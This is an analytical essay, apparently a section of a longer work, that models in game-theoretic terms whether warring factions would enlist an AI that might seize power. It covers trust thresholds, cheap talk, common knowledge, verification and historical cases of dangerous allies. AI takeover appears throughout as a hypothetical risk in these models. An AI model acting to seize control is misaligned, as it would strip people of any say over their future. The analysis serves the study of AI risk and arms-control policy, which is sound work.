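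Defeat and takeover both cover a wide range of outcomes. West Germany and Japan became rich democracies within a generation of total defeat, while Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in the countries it conquered. An AI takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive with no say in their future. A people whose enemy intends to exterminate it has little reason to rate D above zero.

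The two factions may also have different values of D. If the danger from one enlistment is 20%, a faction with a D of 2 would keep a mutual promise to refrain, but a rival with a D of 0 would break it. An agreement that relies on fear of the AI therefore works only if both factions fear it enough.

### Enmity in a race to build AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, represented this preference with a number they called enmity. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

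A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all n teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team gets s on average instead of s(1 − e). But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

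s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance is 50% when enmity is 1 and zero when enmity is 0.5. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other.

D equals (1 − e)/e, where e is enmity. The scale in Armstrong and colleagues' paper stops at e = 1, where D is 0. They note that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave that case out. Their formula still works past e = 1, so the last two rows of this table extend the scale.

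| Enmity e | D | Danger that removes the temptation to enlist alone (w = 0.8) | Chance of disaster in the race (two teams, μ = 1, capabilities unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 10.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −1/3 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 2 | −1/2 | 100% | 75% |

Neither column changes abruptly at e = 1. For the war, the important value is e = 2, where defeat is as far below takeover as victory is above it.

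The paper's more surprising result is that knowing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With enmity at 0.5, two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 42% if everyone knows everyone's, and 56% if each team knows only its own. The formula behind the 56% figure is unreliable for friendly teams, because it still gives a 33% chance of disaster when enmity is zero, even though teams that don't care who wins have no reason to cut corners.

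In the race, unlike the war, some team always builds the AI, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The teams also choose how careful to be, while a faction in the two-by-two table only chooses whether to enlist the AI. A real general staff could likewise hand over a few decisions or all of them. Enmity could therefore affect how much power a faction gives its AI as well as whether it enlists one.

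Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Those are hard to arrange during a war, but a government can still offer its enemy milder terms. If victory is worth 1 and takeover −2, raising the value of defeat from 0 to 0.5 raises D from 2 to 5. The danger needed to remove the temptation then falls from 10.7% to 5.2%. A demand for unconditional surrender has the opposite effect if it makes the enemy expect a worse defeat.

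### A state that rates them equally

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States builds superintelligence to forestall China. The example depends on the United States rating Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so that it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

Katzke and Futerman use the example to answer Nathan Sears, who studied why great powers fail to act on threats to all of humanity. Sears argued that since no state can outlive humanity, a state that puts its own survival first should eliminate such threats. Katzke and Futerman reply that eliminating one may expose the state to a more likely threat to its own survival.

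They rate the two outcomes as equally bad because they adopt realism. As they describe it, the theory treats being at an adversary's total mercy as the worst case for a state. Human extinction is also a worst case, so neither can rank below the other. A foreign ministry may reason this way, but few of the people it serves would agree that being conquered is as bad as everyone dying.

The result changes if the outcomes are rated differently. Let safety from both dangers be worth 1, Chinese dominance 0 and loss of control −D, and suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Building is then worth 0.9 − 0.1D to the United States, and holding back is worth 0.8 − 0.02D. Holding back is better when D is above 1.25, so the United States need only think loss of control somewhat worse than Chinese dominance to prefer holding back.

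But if the United States expects China to lose control half the time, holding back is worth 0.8 − 0.1D. Building is then better by 0.1 however large D is, because the chance of losing control is 10% whether the United States builds or holds back. A government that thinks its rival is reckless can therefore fear extinction above everything else and still build first. A high D favours restraint only if the government believes that restraint makes a takeover less likely.

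### Compton's choice

Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, gave the opposite ranking. In 1942, Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, and how the two concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

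Compton recalled the episode in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Read literally, this rules out any risk, but Compton apparently had a limit in mind. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage in which Buck puts that limit at about three chances in a million. In Horgan's account, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million.

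Either figure implies a very large D. If the bomb guaranteed victory in an otherwise even war, a limit of three in a million gives a D of about 167,000, and a limit of one in three million gives a D of about 1.5 million. Someone with either D would refuse to enlist an AI that had a 0.1% chance of taking over, as long as the enemy also refrained from enlisting one.

The project's actions are less clear evidence. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead because they feared a German bomb, while others calculated the risk of igniting the air. That doesn't contradict Compton's ranking, since designing a bomb could not do that and they could still have called off the test. The test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative when they ran the risk.

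The physicist Hans Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any chance of ignition. He told Horgan that Compton had not seen his calculations. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, because in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule ignition out. A 1946 report found that hot air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

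Compton made the remark long after the bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere, and another physicist disputed his recollection. The remark shows that an official in a war against Hitler could describe defeat as the lesser evil, but not that he would have acted on that view if the calculation had shown a serious risk.

### Better dead than red

Many people in the Cold War seemed to hold the reverse view. An online exhibit, *Better Dead Than Red*, reports that in a poll during the Berlin crisis of 1961, 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism. Taken at face value, this result implies that D was negative for most of the country.

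The British were less sure. During the Berlin crisis, Time reported a Gallup poll that asked whether people would rather be "Red than dead". Of those asked, 31% chose to be Red, 21% preferred nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so the 21% can't all have expected to survive it.

Preferring nuclear war isn't the same as preferring extinction, though. A person might be willing to die so that their country, or at least other countries, could stay free. An AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to benefit from the sacrifice. The slogan also suited a policy of deterrence, since a government that admits it would rather surrender than fight invites threats. Some people who repeated it may have been trying to make war less likely, so it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen if deterrence had failed.

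### What people say now

Recent surveys mostly measure fear of the rival and fear of the AI separately. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. The share who thought it extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 2,000 people.

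A person can want their country to lead in AI and still think an AI takeover would be far worse than coming second. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, the reasons people rated highest for not developing advanced AI were human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race.

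A poll by America's New Majority Project comes closer to comparing the two fears. It found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, while 19% preferred policies that allow it. The prospect of China becoming the world leader weakened support for limits, but rapid development remained a minority position. The poll divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", so its publishers are hardly neutral, but support for limits was almost the same in both groups.

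Those limits would apply only to the United States, so they are closer to lone restraint than to mutual restraint. If a majority accepts them even with China in mind, support for a limit that also bound China might well be higher. But people who want slower development may worry about jobs or prices rather than takeover. "China leads in AI" is also a much milder outcome than conquest, so the poll gives no value for D in a war.

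### Two factions that called in a dangerous ally

Rulers have had to choose between an enemy and a dangerous helper many times, and some left a clear record of which they feared more. In 1085, Alfonso VI of León and Castile captured Toledo, and the small Muslim kingdoms of southern Spain expected to be next. Al-Mu'tamid, ruler of Seville, joined his neighbours in asking for help from the Almoravids, a dynasty that had recently conquered Morocco. Their leader, Yusuf ibn Tashfin, demanded the port of Algeciras as a base, crossed the strait, and defeated Alfonso at Sagrajas in October 1086.

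Al-Mu'tamid apparently knew the risk. Later chroniclers say his son warned him that the man he was inviting in would take his kingdom, and that he answered he would rather herd camels in Africa than pigs in Castile. He may never have said this, but the preference puts D below zero, and a ruler who holds it has no reason to fear his ally more than his enemy.

Yusuf went home after the battle but returned in 1090 and began deposing the rulers who had invited him. His army took Seville in 1091, and Al-Mu'tamid died in exile in Morocco a few years later. Before the city fell, Al-Mu'tamid had asked Alfonso for help against the Almoravids. His ranking had evidently changed once the danger became real, or perhaps he had always valued his throne above either alternative.

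In Seville only one side enlisted an outsider, but in the Byzantine civil war of 1341–1347 both sides sought Turkish help. When the emperor Andronikos III died, his son John V was nine. A regency led by the boy's mother, Anna of Savoy, fought John Kantakouzenos, the late emperor's closest adviser, who had declared himself emperor. Kantakouzenos brought in the fleet and soldiers of Umur, the Turkish ruler of Aydın, and later allied himself with the Ottoman ruler Orhan, who married his daughter in 1346. The regency also hired Turkish troops in 1346, but they plundered instead of fighting Kantakouzenos.

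Kantakouzenos won in 1347, but a second civil war broke out five years later, and he again relied on Ottoman troops. They occupied a fort on the European side of the Dardanelles. When an earthquake brought down the walls of nearby Gallipoli in 1354, the Ottomans moved in and refused to leave. A crusading fleet recaptured the town in 1366. About ten years later, another claimant to the Byzantine throne gave it back to the Ottomans in return for their help against his father.

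Each side in the 1340s seems to have feared the other more than the Turks. The regency's leaders had confiscated Kantakouzenos's property and imprisoned his supporters, so both sides expected defeat to ruin them personally. The visible danger from the Turks was plunder and slave-raiding, which was terrible for the villagers of Thrace but did not threaten the throne. Umur's men had gone home with their loot after each campaign. Constantinople fell to the Turks in 1453, long after everyone choosing an ally in 1346 had died.

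These cases are very weak evidence of how often such an invitation ends in takeover, because they are famous for ending that way. Histories of conquest give little space to helpers who left, as the French army and fleet did after helping the American colonists beat Britain. Factions that considered a dangerous ally and decided against it may have left no record. To estimate p1 (the chance of takeover from one enlistment), a historian would have to count every invitation and every refusal.

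The comparison with an AI is also loose in ways that affect D. The Almoravids deposed Al-Mu'tamid, but most of his subjects kept their homes and their religion, and some welcomed the change. An AI might kill rulers and subjects alike. The Almoravids and Ottomans also had familiar aims, such as land, taxes and the spread of their faith, so a faction could guess what they would do after the war. Both already had armies just across the water, and the Ottomans might have crossed the Dardanelles even if neither Byzantine faction had invited them. In the model, an AI that neither faction enlists stays out of the war.

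## What each side must believe about the other

A faction that fears the AI more than defeat may still enlist it. In an assurance game, its best choice depends on whether the enemy will enlist the AI, which it has to guess. Depending on the payoffs, it may need to be nearly certain that the enemy will hold back before it does the same, or a small chance may be enough.

### How much trust is enough

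Let t be the probability that the rival will refrain, as one faction judges it. For that faction, refraining is worth tR + (1 − t)S and enlisting is worth tT + (1 − t)P. Refraining is the better choice when

t > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the *trust threshold*. R − T is what a faction loses by enlisting the AI when its rival holds back, and P − S is what it loses by holding back when its rival enlists the AI. The larger P − S is relative to R − T, the more a faction must trust its rival before restraint is worthwhile.

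In the earlier example of an assurance game (w at 0.8, D at 2, and a takeover chance of 20% if one faction enlists the AI and 22% if both do), a faction loses 0.26 by enlisting when its enemy refrains and 0.19 by refraining when its enemy enlists. It does better to refrain if it thinks the chance that its enemy will refrain is above 0.19/0.45, or 42%, so it can do better to refrain even if it thinks its enemy is slightly more likely to enlist than not.

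When one enlistment is enough for a takeover, p1 and p2 are the same number, p, and the threshold becomes

(1 − p)(w − 1/2) / (p(D + 1/2))

With w and D as before, it falls quickly as the danger grows:

| Chance of takeover | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 11% | 97% |
| 15% | 68% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 12% |

At 11%, the factions are just above the 10.7% threshold where the prisoner's dilemma ends. Each would now keep its promise, but only if it were at least 97% sure that the other would too. Two armies that have been killing each other for a year will not be that sure, so in practice they would behave as they would in the dilemma.

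The race models give thresholds of the same kind. For Abraham and colleagues, it is the gain from being faster than the rival divided by the shared cost of haste:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

In the example with a gain of 2.4, a country needs 80% confidence in its rival when c is 3, 50% when c is 4.8, and 10% when c is 24. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if defeat is as bad as victory is good, the confidence needed is (1 − q)W/(qX), where q is the chance of doom, W the value of winning and X the cost of doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, an agreement becomes possible once q passes 10%. But each side needs to be 90% sure of the other when q is 11%, and 44% sure when q is 20%.

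### What fear of defeat does to trust

Fear of defeat increases P − S, the loss from cooperating when the other side defects, and so raises the trust threshold. It can't turn the essay's assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The next table uses the essay's model with doom fixed at 9 times as bad as winning is good, while defeat gets worse from row to row. In every row, the game becomes an assurance game at q = 10%.

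| How bad defeat is, compared with how good winning is | Trust threshold when q is 20% | Value of q at which the threshold falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Not bad at all | 29% | 14% |
| Equally large | 44% | 18% |
| Twice as large | 55% | 22% |
| 4 times as large | 67% | 28% |
| 9 times as large (the same as doom) | 80% | 40% |

Hunter Ash's worry about abstaining can raise the confidence a government needs in its rival, but doesn't by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. A government that dreads living under a rival with superintelligence may need to be 80% sure that the rival will also abstain, while a calmer government would need to be only 44% sure.

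In the war, fear of defeat works through D and can raise the threshold just as steeply. Suppose one enlistment is enough to create the danger, which is 30%, and a faction values victory at 100 and takeover at −200. If it values defeat at 0, it will hold back only if it thinks the enemy is at least 28% likely to do the same. If it comes to expect massacres after a surrender, and so values defeat at −100, that figure rises to 70%. Both cases are assurance games, but a peace offer that would have worked before the faction expected massacres would probably fail afterwards.

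### When the rival could do either

A faction with no idea what its enemy will do might treat enlistment and restraint as equally likely. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the choice that does better on that assumption *risk-dominant*. Restraint is risk-dominant when the trust threshold is below one half.

Restraint becomes risk-dominant only at roughly twice the danger that creates an assurance game. In the essay's model, if defeat is as bad as winning is good and doom is 9 times as bad, a takeover risk of 10% creates an assurance game, but restraint becomes risk-dominant at about 18%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the thresholds are 1% and 2%. In the war where one enlistment is enough, they are 10.7% and 19.4%. In Abraham and colleagues' example, c has to reach 2.4 for an assurance game and 4.8 for restraint to be risk-dominant.

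So in the essay's case, when the danger is between about 10% and 18%, both sides would prefer mutual restraint, but each would build if it thought the other was equally likely to build or hold back. Someone who puts the danger at 15% can correctly say that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma and still expect both sides to race.

Even odds are a benchmark, and real beliefs may be higher or lower. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave priority to the equilibrium that both players prefer, arguing that rational players would expect each other to aim for it, but Harsanyi later dropped that priority. Enemies at war have particular reason to doubt that expectation, since each has spent the war trying to mislead the other.

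### What a promise is worth

Each side could try to raise trust by promising to refrain, but Robert Aumann's *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) gives a reason to think that such promises convey nothing. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. Before choosing, each player tells the other that it will cooperate.

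Aumann argued that a player who intended to defect would also promise to cooperate, because it would get 8 if the other player cooperated and only 7 if the other defected. A player who hears the promise therefore learns nothing from it. The trust threshold in this game is 7/8, so the safe course is to defect.

The argument applies whenever T exceeds P. In the war example, a faction that has decided to enlist gets 0.24 if its enemy believes its promise of restraint and −0.05 if its enemy enlists too, so it has good reason to make that promise. T always exceeds P in Abraham and colleagues' model and in the essay's, so Aumann's objection to talk applies to both.

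The exception is when two rival AIs keep each other in check, which can put P slightly above T. A faction planning to enlist would then have no motive to lull the enemy into restraint, so a promise to refrain would be believable.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin replied to Aumann in *Cheap Talk* (1996), which is about messages that can be sent freely and bind nobody. They called a promise *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and *self-signaling* if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. A promise to cooperate in Aumann's game is self-committing but not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin thought his argument had force, but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help two hunters cooperate in hunting the stag.

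Their reply is persuasive when the factions talk before they decide. If a faction expects its enemy to believe its promise, it can get 0.50 by keeping the promise and 0.24 by breaking it, so it has no reason to have decided in advance to break it. The liar in Aumann's argument must be a faction that has already decided to enlist the AI, perhaps because it expects the other side to cheat.

But this defence assumes that both factions fear the AI enough to be in an assurance game. Enemy leaders who thought an AI takeover was no worse than defeat might readily make the promise, then break it as soon as the offensive began. Talking can help the factions coordinate if both fear the AI, but it can't show either one that the other does.

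### Earning trust when the rival's motives are unknown

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd supposes that a state may be one of two types. A trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation, as in an assurance game, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's, and Kydd defines trust as the probability a state gives to the other being trustworthy.

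Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, put numbers on the model:

| | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It alone defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It alone cooperates | −1 | −1 |

If every trustworthy state cooperates and every untrustworthy one defects, a trustworthy state should cooperate when it puts the chance that its rival is trustworthy at one half or more, the trust threshold for these payoffs. It needs more trust than that if some trustworthy states defect out of fear, because the rival is then less likely to cooperate than to be trustworthy.

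In the war, a faction will gain more from enlisting the AI alone (T) than from mutual restraint (R) if it thinks that the AI is probably safe, or that defeat would be as bad as takeover. A faction can therefore be untrustworthy without being wicked or expansionist. To judge its enemy, a faction needs to know how much the enemy's leaders fear the AI, and those leaders may have little reason to reveal this honestly.

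Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that when trust is low, one side can reassure the other with a risky gesture, as long as trustworthy actors will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. They usually will, because both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but an untrustworthy state that makes the gesture also gives up what it could have gained by exploiting the other.

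The game in his book has two rounds, and their stakes can differ. Suppose each state is only 20% confident that the other is trustworthy, well short of the 50% it needs. With the payoffs above, cooperating in the first round identifies a trustworthy state if that round's stakes are between 40% and 67% of the second's. Below 40%, an untrustworthy state has reason to forgo a small gain by cooperating at first, then exploit the other side when more is at stake. Above 67%, even a trustworthy state finds cooperating too risky. Within the range, only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, so each side knows whether the other is trustworthy by the second.

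Such a range exists however low trust is. Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's claim that cooperation between genuine security seekers is possible "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range shrinks as trust falls. At 10% trust it runs from 20% to 25% of the later stakes, and at 5% from 10% to about 11%. At such low trust, a negotiator would have to judge the size of the first step almost exactly. Every level of trust also allows an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside because he thinks it unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to cooperate. When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, players cooperated less than the model predicts, especially when trust started low.

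Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan and in 1988 announced a cut of half a million troops. An expansionist leader would have been reluctant to do either. A faction at war might similarly take its AI off the networks that control one group of drones and let the enemy watch. It would lose little if it never meant to use the AI there, but a good deal if its next offensive depended on doing so.

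Small first steps are less suited to restraint with AI than to troop cuts, though. In Kydd's model, the smaller round is a scaled-down copy of the larger one. But an AI in charge of one group of drones might win a local battle while having almost no chance of taking over the country. The danger may then be too slight to outweigh the advantage, so even a faction that fears a takeover would be tempted to enlist the AI unilaterally. It would give up more by holding back than the model assumes, and the step may have to be large before fear of a takeover favors restraint.

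### Knowing what the other side knows

Both general staffs may conclude that the AI is dangerous enough to make mutual restraint worthwhile and still enlist it. If the northern staff thinks the southern staff considers the AI safe, it will expect the south to enlist it and will do the same in self-defence. The north will also enlist it if it knows the south is worried but thinks the south doesn't know that the north is worried too, because it will then expect the south to enlist it in self-defence. Each further layer of doubt can have the same effect. The danger is *common knowledge* when both staffs know of it, both know that both know of it, and so on without end.

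Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could cooperate only if they had ways to establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. They assume common knowledge in their model, where both countries have the same information and perceptions of the risk. They leave for future work the case where countries perceive the danger differently.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, shows how much a tiny gap in common knowledge can matter, and it can be applied to the two staffs. Both start out thinking that the chance of takeover is probably 5%, and at that level enlisting is best whatever the rival does. Then the north may discover a flaw that puts the chance at 15%. If it does, its computer automatically sends a warning to the south. The south's computer automatically confirms receipt, the north's confirms the confirmation, and so on until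 a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each staff sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

If the south has received no warning, it still thinks the danger is probably 5%, so it enlists the AI. If the north has sent a warning and had no reply, either the warning or the reply was lost. The warning had to travel first, so it is slightly more likely to be the one lost, and the north puts the chance that the south received it at just under one half. When the danger is 15% and one enlistment is enough to create it, the north would have to be 68% sure of the south's restraint to hold back itself, so it enlists too.

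The south faces the same problem if it has received the warning and replied but heard nothing more. Its reply probably got lost, in which case the north is in the position just described and will enlist, so the south enlists too. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. Even if fifty messages had gone back and forth, so that each staff knew that the other knew many times over, both would still enlist. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine real people behaving this way after seeing a message count like 17 on the screen.

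The chain holds only because the trust threshold is above one half. In the 42% example, if the north had sent its warning and heard nothing, it would put the chance that the south had received it at nearly 50%, which is enough for the north to refrain. Both staffs can then hold back after a single successful message. Greater danger makes restraint more attractive and also makes it possible with poorer communication.

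Leaders can shorten the chain of confirmations by learning of the danger together. If engineers from both staffs sit in one room and watch the AI try to seize a simulated command network, everyone sees it and sees the others seeing it, so nobody needs to confirm what the others know. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), on the security dilemma, draws a related distinction between public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, and private ones, which can lead to conflict traps.

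### When each side measures the danger a little differently

The two staffs will never have exactly the same estimate of the danger. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied such small disagreements in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a *global game*, each player gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs and knows that the other does too. Carlsson and van Damme found that this uncertainty removes one of the two equilibria of an assurance game and leaves the risk-dominant one.

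Suppose two staffs each measure the chance of takeover with a small error, and the unrelated AIs they could enlist carry independent risks. With w at 0.8 and D at 2, a staff with a reading clearly below 10.7% enlists an AI no matter what it expects its enemy to do. A staff with a reading just above 10.7% would refrain if it trusted its enemy to do the same. But there is about an even chance that the enemy's reading is lower than its own, and an enemy with a lower reading will enlist. At that level of danger, an even chance that the enemy will refrain isn't enough to justify refraining, so this staff enlists too. A staff with a slightly higher reading must then expect an enemy with a reading just below its own to enlist. That gives it the same reason to enlist, and the reasoning extends to higher readings.

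The same reasoning also works down from high readings. A staff with a reading clearly above 12% refrains whatever its enemy does, so a staff with a reading just below 12% can expect about an even chance that its enemy will refrain. That is enough for it to refrain too. The two processes meet at about 11.3%, where an even chance is exactly enough. Staffs with readings below that enlist the AI and staffs with readings above it refrain, although in principle both equilibria exist everywhere between 10.7% and 12%.

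The downward process needs a starting point. There must be some level of danger, however unlikely, at which a faction would refrain even if its enemy had enlisted. The war has such a level if a second enlistment adds enough danger:

| Danger added by the second enlistment | Assurance game begins | Restraint becomes risk-dominant | Restraint becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 19.4% | Never |
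| Half as much as an independent risk | 10.7% | 14.4% | 24% |
| As much as an independent risk | 10.7% | 11.3% | 12% |

In Abraham and colleagues' model no such level exists, because the shared cost c makes no difference to a country whose rival has already accelerated. Fear that the rival will accelerate can still spread upwards from low readings of c, and in the example it rules out restraint for any reading below 4.8. No matching confidence spreads downwards from high readings, so above 4.8 restraint is possible, but both countries may also accelerate, however much they fear the shared danger. The same is true of a war in which the first row of the table applies.

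Whether a second enlistment adds danger therefore affects beliefs as well as payoffs. If it does, each side knows that a sufficiently frightened enemy would hold back whatever the other side did, and this makes a less frightened side more willing to hold back too. If one enlistment already creates the full danger, no degree of fear guarantees that either side will hold back.

The result also depends on the staffs having mostly private information. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later found that if players also share an accurate enough public signal, both equilibria can return. A published safety evaluation that both sides trusted could therefore make restraint possible at readings where private doubts would have ruled it out. It would also make mutual enlistment possible again at higher readings.

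### How good inspection has to be

*The Manhattan Trap* is hopeful about cooperation. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would break an agreement only if the probability that its rival was complying fell below a critical level. That level is always below 100%, and they say it falls as the gap in payoffs between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. They conclude that because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, verification could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

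They are right that the level is below certainty, because every assurance game has a trust threshold below 100%. In their payoff table, once the two misplaced entries are swapped, the threshold is only 11%. But the threshold depends on R − T and P − S, not on the gap they name, R − P, and that gap can widen while the threshold rises. In the fear-of-defeat table above, when defeat goes from being as bad as winning is good to being as bad as doom, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual building nearly triples, from 1.8 to 5 times the value of winning, yet the threshold rises from 44% to 80%.

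The paper's worked example also sets a stricter condition than its conclusion. With a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, the United States holds back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. If both states reason this way and would be evenly matched in a race, the threshold falls to 82%. States that put survival first and equate defeat with destruction need the most assurance, unless the danger from the AI is much larger than 10%.

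How good inspectors must be depends on the trust they start from. Suppose they catch an enlistment with probability v and never accuse the innocent. If they report nothing, a faction that began with trust t should now have trust of

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − v))

A faction that starts from an even chance needs a v of at least 78% to reach 82%, and one that starts from 20% needs about 94%. If the threshold is 42%, a faction that starts from 20% needs inspectors who catch 66% of enlistments, and one that starts from an even chance needs no inspectors. Imperfect verification is therefore enough when the danger is well above the minimum for an assurance game, or when each side already sees about an even chance that the other will abstain.

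Inspectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose a faction is 90% confident that its enemy is refraining, and its inspectors catch 80% of enlistments but also wrongly accuse 10% of enemies that refrain. After an alarm, the faction's confidence drops to 53%. A faction with a 42% threshold would still refrain, while one with an 82% threshold would enlist at once. An enemy that knows this has to worry about the inspectors' errors as well as the AI.

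Katzke and Futerman add that verification might matter less than reputation. They argue that if each side knew the other to be rational, both would see that neither had any reason to defect. This doesn't follow in an assurance game, where two rational factions will both enlist the AI if each expects the other to, and both expectations will be correct. Katzke and Futerman also expect trust to strengthen as states watch each other comply. In Kydd's model, that happens only if an untrustworthy state would not also comply at first in order to cheat when it mattered more.

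The last difficulty is that inspection can be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman discuss Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Satellite photographs of data centres reveal little else, but they can't show whether an army has enlisted an AI that already exists. To confirm that human officers are choosing the targets, an inspector might have to watch them do it, and would then know where they planned to attack next.

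## When one side is losing or thinks the AI is safe

In most of the models so far, the factions are evenly matched and agree about how dangerous the AI is. Few wars stay even for long, and enemy staffs could easily interpret the same safety report differently. A difference in strength or in perceived danger can leave one side with the payoffs of an assurance game while the other still has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

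### Uneven odds

Let a be a faction's chance of winning if neither side enlists the AI, and v its chance if it alone enlists and no takeover happens. Mutual restraint is then worth a, and enlisting alone is worth (1 − p1)v − p1·D. Against a rival that refrains, the faction does better to refrain too when

p1 > (v − a)/(v + D)

For two equal sides, a is one half and v equals w, so the formula reduces to the earlier test. The table applies the formula to three positions in a war.

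| Position | a | v | Highest p1 at which enlisting alone pays, D = 2 | The same, D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 10% | 50% | 16% | 80% |
| Even | 50% | 80% | 10.7% | 37.5% |
| Winning | 90% | 98% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The winning side can gain only 8 points by enlisting the AI, and it puts an almost certain victory at risk. The losing side can gain 40 points, and it has less to lose because it will probably lose the war anyway. Rising danger from the AI therefore deters the winning side first.

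When D is 2 and the chance of takeover is between 2.7% and 16%, the winning side would keep a mutual promise to refrain and the losing side would break it. Suppose the chance is 10% whether one side enlists or both do. The losing side gets 0.25 by enlisting alone and 0.10 under mutual restraint, so it enlists. Expecting this, the winning side also enlists, because it would get 0.61 by enlisting and 0.25 by holding back. Both sides end up worse off than if neither had enlisted. The winning side gets 0.61 instead of 0.90, and the losing side gets −0.11 instead of 0.10.

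If the two AIs carry independent risks and p1 is above 13.8%, the winning side prefers to hold back even if its enemy has enlisted an AI. When p1 is between 13.8% and 16%, only the losing side enlists one, much as in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

These figures assume that the AI can turn a nearly lost war into an even one, which may overstate what it can do. An AI that raises an even side's chance of winning from 50% to 80% multiplies its odds by four. The same fourfold improvement would raise a losing side's chance from 10% to only 31%, and enlisting alone would then be worthwhile only up to a danger of 9%. For a side with a 2% chance, the limit would be 2.7%, because even a very good AI could hardly save it. On this assumption, the faction most tempted to enlist the AI is one that is behind but still has a substantial chance of winning. With a 30% chance, it would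 accept a danger of up to 12.6%. The winning side stays cautious on either assumption.

The danger can also make a peace settlement possible. Suppose the danger is 10% and the sides agree on terms worth 0.30 to the losing side and 0.70 to the winning side. The losing side would get 0.25 by breaking the agreement and enlisting the AI alone, and the winning side would get 0.68, so each would keep the agreement if it trusted the other to. The same is true of any terms that give the losing side between 0.25 and 0.32. Without the AI, the losing side could have expected only 0.10 from fighting on. Its willingness to enlist a dangerous AI gets it better terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate that willingness.

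### Gambling for resurrection

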